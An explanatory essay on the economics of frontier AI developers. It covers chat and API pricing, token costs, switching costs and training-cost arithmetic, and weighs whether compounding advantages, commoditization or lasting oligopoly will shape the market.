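# Are AI Developers' Chat Assistants and APIs Heading for a Winner-Take-All Arms Race?

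## What is sold, who sells it, and what "winner-take-all" and "arms race" mean

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that can answer questions, write software and do office work. Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train such models at or near the best available level. They include OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; and Google, through its AI division Google DeepMind. They sell much the same products to much the same customers, and each spends heavily on its next model. People who study the industry disagree about whether this will lead to one dominant company, a price war over interchangeable models, or several lasting competitors.

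### How a model reaches its customers

Most people use a model through a chat assistant, an app or web page where they type or speak and get an answer. The basic version is free, and paid plans allow more use and include better models. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans for individuals, with Business and Enterprise plans for organisations. Anthropic similarly offers Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans for its assistant, Claude. Pro costs $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200, according to IntuitionLabs (2025), an AI services firm that last updated its guide to Claude's prices in December 2026.

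Advertising is the newer source of revenue. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* allows ads below answers on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence on the answers.

Programmers and businesses more often buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. They usually pay by the token, a small unit of text. Many use the model to build their own products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these buyers deployers and gives the example of Cursor, a code editor that combines models from several developers with its own instructions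 and tools. People who use Cursor need not care which developer's model wrote a given line of code.

The remaining route is to build the model into products customers already use. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and Anthropic sells Claude for Microsoft 365, Outlook and the Chrome browser. On iPhones, Apple's Siri can pass requests to ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac's history of the GPT-5 models. The big cloud companies also resell models to their business customers. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service. Claude is available on Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud, so Google earns money from a rival to its own Gemini models.

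These routes overlap. Anthropic's Max and Ultra subscriptions include $100 and $200 a month of API credit, and OpenAI bills some ChatGPT Enterprise customers by the token. Both companies also sell agents, which are models set up to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI's are Codex, for programming, and ChatGPT Work; Anthropic's best-known agent is Claude Code. Anyone measuring the chat market or the API market has to decide where to count these products.

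### One API request, from customer to model and back

The customer creates an API key, a secret string that the developer uses to identify which account to charge. The customer's software then sends the key with each request. In the simplest example that OpenAI gives to new programmers, the request contains only the name of a model (GPT-6 Astra) and some text asking for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn. OpenAI's computers split the text into tokens and run the model, which produces its answer token by token. They then send the finished text back to the customer's software.

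A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The reply comes with a count of the tokens used. A sample reply in OpenRouter's *Simple String Input*, part of the documentation of a service that gives access to many developers' models through one interface (an aggregator), has 12 tokens in and 45 tokens out. The charge follows from a short formula:

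cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. At those prices, an exchange with 12 input tokens and 45 output tokens would cost about a fifth of a cent on Astra and a twentieth of a cent on Sol.

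Agents run up larger bills because they read and write far more. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The input costs 25 cents, the output 37.5 cents and the hour of running time 8 cents, totalling 70.5 cents. If Anthropic's servers have recently processed 40,000 of the input tokens and still hold them in a cache (a temporary store), those tokens cost a tenth of the usual price and the total falls to 52.5 cents. This discount gives the customer a small reason to stay with one supplier in the middle of a job, but it ends when the cache expires, after at most an hour at Anthropic and twelve hours at OpenAI.

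The customer buys computation and the text it produces. The developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, to itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters instead, so any firm with enough hardware can run the model itself.

Programmers can also send the same request to the same model through another company. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells them to keep using OpenAI's software and change the key, the web address and the form of the model's name. Switching to a different developer's model also changes the answers.

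### Who sells what

The table compares six American companies. Entries marked 2024 describe the market in November 2024, when *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) surveyed it. The other entries describe 2026 unless they give another date. SpaceXAI began as Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Company | Chat assistant | Models through an API or cloud | Inside other products |
|---|---|---|---|
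| OpenAI | ChatGPT, with the Codex and Work agents | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Word, Excel, PowerPoint |
| Anthropic | Claude, with the Claude Code agent | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Microsoft 365, Outlook, Chrome |
| Google | Gemini (2024) | Gemini models (2024); Anthropic's models | Gmail, Google Docs (2024) |
| Microsoft | Copilot (2024) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Microsoft Office (2024) |
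| Meta | Muse Spark, in Meta's own apps | Muse Spark | Other firms' servers, as free Llama weights (to 2025) |
| SpaceXAI | Grok (2024) | Grok models (2024) | The social network X (2024) |

Meta has changed its strategy. Through 2025 it gave away the weights of its Llama models, which did little harm to its business because it makes its money from advertising. Xu and colleagues note that in 2026 it offered Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models the same way.

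Prices overlap as well. According to IntuitionLabs, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 and $10. OpenAI and Anthropic also both charge $10 per thousand web searches by the model. But even when token prices are equal, a job can cost more with one model than another, since one may need many more tokens to finish the same work.

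### What would count as winning

In a winner-take-all market, one firm ends up with nearly all the sales and rivals cannot easily dislodge it. A market where the leader's share falls from 90 percent one year to 40 percent the next is therefore not winner-take-all. Winner-take-most is a weaker outcome, in which one leader has well over half of the sales while smaller rivals survive. In a stable oligopoly, a few firms keep substantial shares for many years, though their ranking may change.

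Tipping is the process by which a small lead grows by itself until one firm dominates. Korinek and Vipra describe how this happened with many digital platforms in the early 2000s. A first mover appeared, rivals rushed in, and everyone lost money for years. A shake-out then left one platform, or a few, earning monopoly profits. Economists look for four conditions that make tipping likely.

Large fixed costs are the easiest to see in AI. If training a model costs F and answering each request costs c, the average cost per request over q requests is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is 13 cents per request if spread over a billion requests, and 0.13 cents if spread over a hundred billion. A bigger seller can therefore charge less and still cover its costs. Rising training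 costs also reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as other people join, as with the telephone. Korinek and Vipra find AI quite different from older platforms in this respect, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when someone else signs up. New users can help indirectly, because developers can train on what they type, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard this data as the main source of better models.

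Switching costs are everything a customer loses or pays by moving to another supplier, apart from the new supplier's price. Economists call it lock-in when these costs are high enough to keep a customer from taking a better offer elsewhere. Habit and expertise both add to switching costs. Xu and colleagues point out that a deployer's staff learn how one family of models behaves and where it fails, and that some of this knowledge is useless with another family. Multi-homing, the use of two or more competing suppliers at once, reduces lock-in. Cursor does this routinely. Households have less reason to, since the flat monthly fee for a second assistant is expensive for anyone who would use it only occasionally.

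The last condition is that customers have little taste for variety. Under vertical differentiation, customers agree on which model is best and disagree only about whether it is worth the money, so at equal prices they would all pick the same one. Horizontal differentiation means that customers prefer different products at the same price, as when a programmer likes one assistant and a novelist another. The more horizontal differentiation a market has, the more room it has for several firms.

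Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The index only measures shares at one point in time, so it would stay at 3,800 even if the three firms swapped places every year.

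It also depends on who counts as one firm. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30 percent. They add 2,421 points to the index if counted as separate companies and 4,761 if counted as one supplier with 69 percent.

### Three claims that can come apart

Products can converge, one firm can take the market, and firms can be in an arms race, each without the other two being true, but discussions of this market often don't separate these claims.

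Firms can sell much the same thing, and even race, for decades without producing one winner. The Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737 carry similar numbers of passengers over similar distances, and a new airliner costs billions to develop. Similar products and high fixed costs can favour a single winner, yet two firms remained after Lockheed stopped building airliners in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. In many countries, three or four mobile operators persist even though they sell nearly identical service and build each new generation of equipment because their rivals are building it. Governments influenced both markets, by supporting Airbus and by licensing radio spectrum, so neither is a forecast for AI.

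In November 2024, the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly converged in quality by one measure, yet OpenAI was still far ahead in users and revenue. Korinek and Vipra looked at a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. OpenAI's top model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's and a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, where 50 percent would mean the two models were evenly matched.

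An arms race is a contest in which each firm spends more, or moves faster, because its rivals do, so that much of the effort cancels out. If two developers each double their training budgets to keep up with each other and end with the market shares they started with, they have been in an arms race, even though customers got better models. Rising spending is not enough to prove an arms race, because a growing market would justify more spending anyway. Quick replies to a rival's release are not enough either, because they fit both an arms race and ordinary competition. Korinek and Vipra observed such replies from OpenAI, which repeatedly released an update soon after another developer took the top of the leaderboard, as Google DeepMind did in August 2024.

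The belief that one company will win the market can be enough to start a race. The platform companies of the 2000s accepted years of losses because each hoped to be the only one to survive, and most of them were wrong. AI developers could likewise race for a monopoly that never forms.

Some people think advantages in computing power, data and AI-assisted research will compound until one or two firms win the market. Others expect the models themselves to become cheap and interchangeable, with profits and lock-in shifting to the products around them. A third group thinks several developers will last because customers want different things from them.

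## The case that advantages compound until one or two firms win

The belief that one or two firms will win rests on a feedback loop. A developer with a slightly better model gets more customers. Those customers bring money and data, which help it build an even better model. A lead that began by luck could then grow until nobody else can catch up.

Two groups of economists made this case in 2024. Korinek and Vipra started from the forces that had tipped older digital markets, including economies of scale and scope, feedback from user data, and user inertia. These are all forms of increasing returns, meaning that the bigger a firm gets, the more easily it grows. They added a new force, which is that AI products, unlike search engines and online shops, help to design their own successors.

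Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj begin *Old Moats for New Models* with a framework that the economist David Teece published in 1986 on who profits from a new technology. An inventor does well if it can keep the knowledge to itself. If the knowledge leaks, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to turn an invention into a business, such as factories or a sales force.

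Azoulay and colleagues expect the knowledge behind AI models to leak, and argue that neither patents nor secrecy will keep rivals out for long. But they list six complementary assets that a few large firms could keep from everyone else: computing facilities, the capacity to run models for many users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the information that users generate. In May 2023 a leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because outsiders were improving open models so cheaply. Azoulay and colleagues think secret technology was rarely what protected leading firms anyway. Rivals understood how Google's search engine and Amazon's shop worked, but this did little to help them compete.

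They forecast an oligopoly rather than a single winner, in which a few incumbents own the models and startups build applications on top, much as app developers do on smartphones. They saw one good chance of avoiding this, if a "rogue" giant gave its models away to hurt the others. Meta was doing so at the time, but they doubted it would last. Meta has since changed course, though other developers still publish their weights.

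### Training costs limit how many firms can stay

Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion training equally good models and sell usage in units of a million tokens. If the larger firm sells 10 billion units before its model is obsolete and the smaller firm sells 2.5 billion, training costs the larger firm $1 per unit and the smaller firm $4.

The smaller firm doesn't have to charge $3 more, because the $10 billion is a sunk cost. It has already spent the money and can't get it back by closing down. Its price today depends on the cost of running the model, say $3 a unit. If the larger firm charges $5, the smaller one can match that price and take in $2 more than it spends on every unit. So it is better off staying in the market, even though it will never earn back what it spent on training.

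The next model is a different matter, because nobody has paid for it yet. Suppose it costs $20 billion.

| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Training cost per unit | $1 | $4 |
| Takings above running costs, at $5 a unit | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Takings minus the first model's training cost | $10 billion gain | $5 billion loss |
| Share of the next model that takings would cover | All of it | A quarter |

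The larger firm can put its revenue into the next model, while the smaller one has to raise another $15 billion and persuade its backers that the next model will sell better than this one did.

The same arithmetic limits the number of firms. Together, the two firms take in $25 billion above running costs. If they split the market evenly, each gets $12.5 billion, which is enough to train a $10 billion model. If the training cost doubles to $20 billion while the market stays the same size, only one firm can cover that cost. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

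The market would have to grow quickly to offset this. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a new model would cost about $30 billion a year later, and even the larger firm in the example couldn't afford it unless its sales grew. The tripling can't continue forever, because no industry can outgrow the whole economy, but a few more years of it could drive out many competitors.

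Some AI startups have already dropped out of the race. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three. But Elon Musk's xAI reached third place on a public leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, because Musk was willing to pay. High training costs keep out firms without money, but a well-funded newcomer can still enter without existing customers.

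A price war would make sales matter even less. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. If the price in the example fell to $3, neither firm would earn anything to put towards its next model, not even the one selling four times as much. The firm with the richest investors or a profitable business elsewhere would survive. One firm might still win, but not necessarily the one with the most customers.

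### One model behind several products

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products together for less than separate firms could. Suppose the larger firm sells 4 billion of its 10 billion units through its chat assistant, 3 billion through its API and 3 billion through its agents. A specialist that trained an equally good model for agents alone, and sold the same 3 billion units, would spend $3.33 per unit on training, compared with the larger firm's $1. The larger firm may have to fine-tune the model for each use by training it further on examples from that field, but Korinek and Vipra say fine-tuning costs far less than the original training.

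This is a good reason to think few specialists will train their own frontier models, and most don't need to. Cursor, the code editor, rents models from several developers and so shares in their economies of scope without paying for a training run. But it depends on suppliers that control the models and sell coding agents themselves, which is the weakness Azoulay and colleagues worry about.

Economies of scope give the leaders much less of an advantage over one another, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use their models for chat, API access and agents.

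### What one user is worth to another

Chat assistants lack the strong network effects that helped a few firms dominate social media. People can switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing touch with friends, so a rival with a better model can win them over one at a time. Advantages therefore have to compound mostly through developers' lower costs, better data or faster research.

OpenAI has tried to create network effects. In November 2023 it began letting customers build custom versions of ChatGPT, some of which connect to outside services such as travel planning. Customers built more than a hundred thousand, and Korinek and Vipra thought this might be the first step towards making ChatGPT a platform. If people chose an assistant for its add-ons, and companies wrote add-ons for the assistant with the most users, a small lead in users could grow by itself. But a company that has written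 an add-on for one assistant can usually write one for another, so this effect is weaker than the one that keeps people on the same social network as their friends.

Usage data can also compound an advantage, though less directly. *Neural Network Effects*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary of work by Korinek and Vipra, describes a loop in which better models attract more users, whose data then improve the models. When a programmer rejects an agent's change or a user rephrases a question, the developer gets a hint about where the model failed. Developers can collect many such failures and train on them.

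The strength of the loop depends on how much the extra data improves the model. Suppose a model's error rate falls in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data. The exponent is made up, but the curve has the usual shape, in which each improvement takes more data than the last. If a firm had four times as much data as its rival, its model would make 13 percent fewer errors, and the firm would have to quadruple its data again to cut errors by another 13 percent. The smaller firm also learns more from each new user. As Korinek and Vipra note, the economist Joshua Gans has shown that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind when returns to data fall fast enough.

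Developers can also use computers to generate training data, known as synthetic data. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that about 70 percent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. A firm with few users can therefore make up for having less usage data by spending more on computing power, which makes usage data less of a barrier and computing power more of one.

Data that nobody can easily recreate is a better candidate for a lasting advantage. From 2023 a growing number of publishers blocked the programs that collect text for training, and a survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's. Developers that copied those sites earlier may still have the text. Google can train on YouTube, and Meta on Facebook and Instagram. Such data gives a developer a head start, but the advantage doesn't necessarily compound, because selling more subscriptions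 doesn't by itself give the developer more of it.

### Turning revenue into computing power

A developer with more revenue can rent more chips, run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent $5 billion, about 29 percent of that revenue, on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss, and Anthropic has also signed much larger long-term commitments.

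Computing power also helps a developer hire, because researchers want to work where they can train the best models. Korinek and Vipra report that employers use access to chips as a recruiting tool. New firms often have to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Good researchers find ways to get more out of each chip. Money, chips and staff therefore reinforce one another, and I see no comparable loop for most of the other assets on the economists' list.

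Sales aren't a developer's only source of money, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The amount raised equals about two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. A developer with a small market share can therefore keep up for as long as someone is willing to fund it.

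Investors can also strengthen a leader by refusing to fund anyone else. In October 2024, OpenAI made investors in its funding round agree not to invest in its rivals, according to Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic was evidently still able to raise money. But if investors lost patience with every developer except the leader, the $15 billion the smaller firm lacks would become a real obstacle, and this could happen quickly.

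### When a lead grows and when it shrinks

All these loops face the same opposing force, which is that rivals copy. A simple rule shows how the two interact:

next lead = current lead × (1 + r) × (1 − d)

Here r is how much the leader adds to its lead between one model and the next by reinvesting its advantages, and d is the share of the lead that rivals then copy or rediscover. The rule is only an illustration, since nobody has measured either number.

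If r = 0.3 and rivals copy a tenth of the lead in each generation of models, the lead is multiplied by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 per generation. A six-month lead then grows to about thirteen months after five generations. If rivals copy four tenths, the factor is 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, and the same lead shrinks to less than two months, even though the leader reinvests equally well.

The lead holds steady when d = r ÷ (1 + r), which is about 0.23 for r = 0.3. If r rose to 1, the leader would double its lead before any copying, and rivals would have to copy half of the doubled lead each time just to stop it growing. People who expect one winner therefore need to show that r is high or d is low, not just that the leader has advantages.

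Secrecy lowers d. Most laboratories published their findings about model design quite freely before ChatGPT came out, but Korinek and Vipra say fierce competition has since ended this. They suggest governments could reverse the change by requiring developers to share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools. Both measures would raise d, though Korinek and Vipra warn that sharing powerful technology could be dangerous.

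The value of d also depends on what a rival is trying to copy. A good researcher who changes employers can take along knowledge of a training method, but not a data centre. Azoulay and colleagues make this point about complementary assets, and it explains how the people who say AI firms have no secrets and the people who say they have deep moats can both be right. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, so d for methods was not close to zero.

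### AI that speeds up AI research

Research automation could raise r far more than the older sources of advantage. Korinek and Vipra reason that a laboratory with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version, and then have even better models to work with. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner leaves all competitors behind. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Korinek and Vipra add the condition that further progress must not become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, a laboratory that doubles its research speed only keeps improving its models at the old pace.

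Developers now treat this as a practical goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. People first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. Agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a future stage that Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents could build and train models themselves, but its date is unknown. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60 percent chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

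Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that reading is right, Anthropic has told investors that it accepts a large part of the compounding argument. A prospectus is weak evidence that the argument is true, though, because companies use these documents both to attract buyers for their shares and to warn them of anything that might go wrong.

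OpenAI has published more about its progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

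Doubling in seven months is fast, but these are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that agents do 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the tasks that agents finish. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Agents would have to do nine tenths of the work instantly to make it go ten times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measurements. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

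Automation is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. If a laboratory's 1,000 researchers each used the median amount on 250 working days, the total would be $600 million a year. Like training, this is a fixed cost that a firm with more sales can bear more easily. A developer that owns its computing power pays less than list price, but the chips its researchers use can't serve customers at the same time.

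### If every leading developer automates at once

In the lead rule, r measures what the leader gains on its rivals. If OpenAI's agents double the speed of its research and Anthropic's agents do the same, both companies get better models sooner and neither gains on the other. Their own accounts suggest they are at roughly similar stages. A laggard can also rent good agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this improvement in models already available to the public. The leader's private advantage is therefore the difference between its best internal model and whatever its rivals can build or buy.

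That difference might still matter a great deal, depending on why the rivals are behind. Suppose a follower trails by six months, and automation doubles both firms' speed. If the follower does its own research and is behind only because it has more left to do, it can now reach the leader's current level in three months, which halves the lead. But if it mainly copies, and always needs six months to study a new release and train its own version, the delay stays the same and the gap in ability doubles, because the leader gets twice as far in that time.

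If research ran at ten times today's speed, a developer one month behind the leader would be behind by what now takes ten months. This is the strongest argument for a single winner, because a delay that hardly matters now could become decisive. The argument holds only if research speeds up that much, copying doesn't speed up with it, and the leader can keep its best model to itself while still earning enough to pay for the next one. A smaller speed-up would more likely favour the few developers that can afford large numbers of agents, without determining which of them comes first.

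## The case that models become commodities and lock-in moves to the products around them

A leading developer can reinvest profits from its lead only if customers pay more than the model costs to run. Some economists and computer scientists doubt that customers will do so for long. If several developers sell nearly identical models, they may undercut each other until none earns enough to pay for its next model.

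*Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, gives the fullest version of this argument. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton University, where Kapur is a visiting fellow. They predict that selling access to models will be a poor business, but that developers can still prosper by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

### The "no moat" memo

Narayanan and Kapur trace the first half of their argument to a Google memo leaked in 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. They noted that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

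The employee, a Google researcher, had watched outsiders make rapid progress for two months. In February 2023 Meta announced a model, LLaMA, and within about a week someone leaked its weights. Universities and hobbyists then adapted it cheaply. Some used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of corrections and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Researchers at several universities trained Vicuna, a model based on LLaMA, for $300. Koala, from the University of California, Berkeley, cost $100, and people who compared its answers with ChatGPT's preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

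The researcher concluded that Google and OpenAI had no secrets worth guarding, because their staff kept leaving for other companies. The researcher also argued that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that giant models were a handicap because outsiders could improve small ones faster. The researcher wanted Google to publish some models and profit from owning the platform that others built on, as it had with Android.

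The researcher was right that knowledge would spread, but underestimated how much the outsiders had relied on companies' models. Meta had paid for LLaMA's original training, and Vicuna's makers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Customers also kept paying for the leaders' models even though they could download free ones.

Narayanan and Kapur argue that two or three leading developers with equally good models would be enough to ruin the business, even if free models didn't catch up completely.

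### How two sellers compete away their profits

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the mechanism in 1883. Suppose two developers sell identical models, priced in units of a million tokens. Each unit costs $3 to provide and sells for $5, and the developers split a market of 10 billion units evenly. Each developer then earns $10 billion above its running costs.

If one of them cuts its price to $4.90, every customer moves to it. It earns $1.90 on all 10 billion units, or $19 billion, and its rival earns nothing. The rival's best reply is to cut to $4.80, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $3. The cuts stop there because a lower price would lose money on every sale and a higher one would lose every customer. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to produce the price one would expect from hundreds.

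Training costs don't stop the fall, because both developers have already spent that money.

Narayanan and Kapur accept that most firms find a way out of the paradox, but they think AI models meet its conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar ability, and customers can see this from hundreds of public benchmarks. (Apple, by contrast, advertises computers that "just work" and avoids inviting comparisons of processor speed.) Training methods spread quickly, so the developers' costs are similar too. Data centres can serve customers almost anywhere, so developers can't charge more in some places the way a railway could in a town that no other line reached. Developers can change prices whenever they like, and an agreement to keep them high would probably fail because customers could turn to cheaper models just below the frontier. Customers can also switch developers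 easily, using software that routes requests to any developer's model.

In Bertrand's model, though, firms choose a price only once. OpenAI and Anthropic set prices again with every release, so each has less reason to cut prices if it expects the other to match. In late 2026 they charged identical list prices for their best models. Bertrand's model predicts equal prices, but two firms quietly avoiding a price war would also charge the same, so their profit margins are better evidence of whether they are competing on price.

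### Railways, airlines and optical fibre

Narayanan and Kapur also compare AI with six older industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity ended up with thin margins, and many went bankrupt. American railways did very well until about 1860, before capacity caught up with demand. In the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and the companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit, often too little to cover their cost of capital. Most of the benefit went to customers and to businesses that used the infrastructure, such as internet companies that sent traffic over cheap fibre.

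Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave by charging them to move their data out, rewarding them for committing to future spending, and offering services that their software came to depend on. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that an industry with such high capital costs can keep good margins only if it comes to resemble software or if very few firms remain. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades because their products cost almost nothing to copy and are hard for customers to replace.

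Six hand-picked industries can't establish a law, especially when two of them are exceptions. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar also disputes the cause. He thinks regulation was the main reason railways, electricity companies and telecom companies couldn't keep more of the value they created. If so, their poor returns are a weak guide to AI companies, which can set their own prices. His explanation fits American airlines less well, since they have set their own fares since 1978 and still earn little.

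Could developers accept thin margins and make up for them in volume? Narayanan and Kapur think the numbers don't work:

annual revenue needed = investment ÷ years to recover it ÷ profit margin

Companies will invest an estimated $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering $4 trillion over five years takes $800 billion a year, which requires $16 trillion of annual revenue at a 5 percent net margin. Recovering $8 trillion would require $32 trillion of annual revenue, a quarter of the world's current GDP.

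This overstates the problem. Net margin is what remains after a company subtracts all its costs, including depreciation, the yearly charge for wearing out its equipment, so a company with a 5 percent net margin has already recovered that year's share of its investment. The formula works only if the margin is measured before any charge for equipment. A 50 percent margin measured that way would bring the requirement down to between $1.6 trillion and $3.2 trillion a year. The investment would still need an enormous market, though not an impossible one. Even the lower figure is more than twenty times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

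### From tokens to "digital workers"

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for developers to escape commoditization. The first is for one firm to gain near-monopoly control, perhaps because its models begin to improve themselves and leave everyone else behind. They call that scenario highly implausible, although Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company's business plan depends on something close to it. The second, more likely way is to sell something more than a model.

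They picture the possible products as a stack. At the bottom, developers sell raw tokens through an API. The next layer contains products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which have their own features and stored histories. Above these is software that uses a company's internal records to handle its routine work. In that layer, developers have to compete with established suppliers like Microsoft.

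The top layer is "digital workers", agents that companies use more like employees than tools. Narayanan and Kapur think Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first of these from a major developer. An agent that worked with every team would pick up unwritten knowledge of how the company operates, and the company might find it almost impossible to stop using it. Its developer could also compete for the money companies spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. For the same reasons, Narayanan and Kapur expect digital workers to meet the most resistance.

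These products could restore profits even if the models stay identical. For example, suppose that switching to a rival's agent would cost a company $500,000 in staff time and lost work, and that the company plans two years ahead. Its current supplier can charge up to $250,000 a year more than the rival before the company would save money by switching.

Narayanan and Kapur list five kinds of barrier, which they call moats, that could create such costs or help developers profit from them.

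| Barrier | How it works | What exists already | Their doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Memory, documents and working routines build up around one supplier's agent | OpenAI's Company Knowledge and Anthropic's Claude Cowork are early attempts | Much of the data sits in other firms' systems, and open standards could make agents replaceable |
| Ecosystem | The product improves as more customers and outside programmers use it | Very little: OpenAI's store for custom GPTs failed, and Claude's plugins are too thin to hold customers | Companies are reluctant to let developers train on their data |
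| Commercial | Long contracts, prepaid credits and bundles make leaving expensive | Developers already use such contracts; Google and Microsoft can also bundle | Large buyers will demand the right to leave, and regulators can easily spot restrictive contracts |
| Behavioural | People lose skills, learn one product's habits or grow attached to it | User protests made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o | Some of the effects are speculative |
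| Pricing | Developers charge for results, such as a resolved customer complaint | A few experiments | Unlikely soon, because developers can't measure the results well |

The last of these is mostly a way to profit from lock-in that already exists. It is also easy to game. If a developer earned a fee for each resolved support ticket, customers could put several problems into one ticket, and the developer could close tickets without fixing anything.

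The most speculative behavioural barrier concerns what economists call credence goods, such as legal advice, which buyers can't judge even after they receive them. A company that can't tell which assistant writes the better strategy paper may stay with the name it trusts, even if switching costs nothing.

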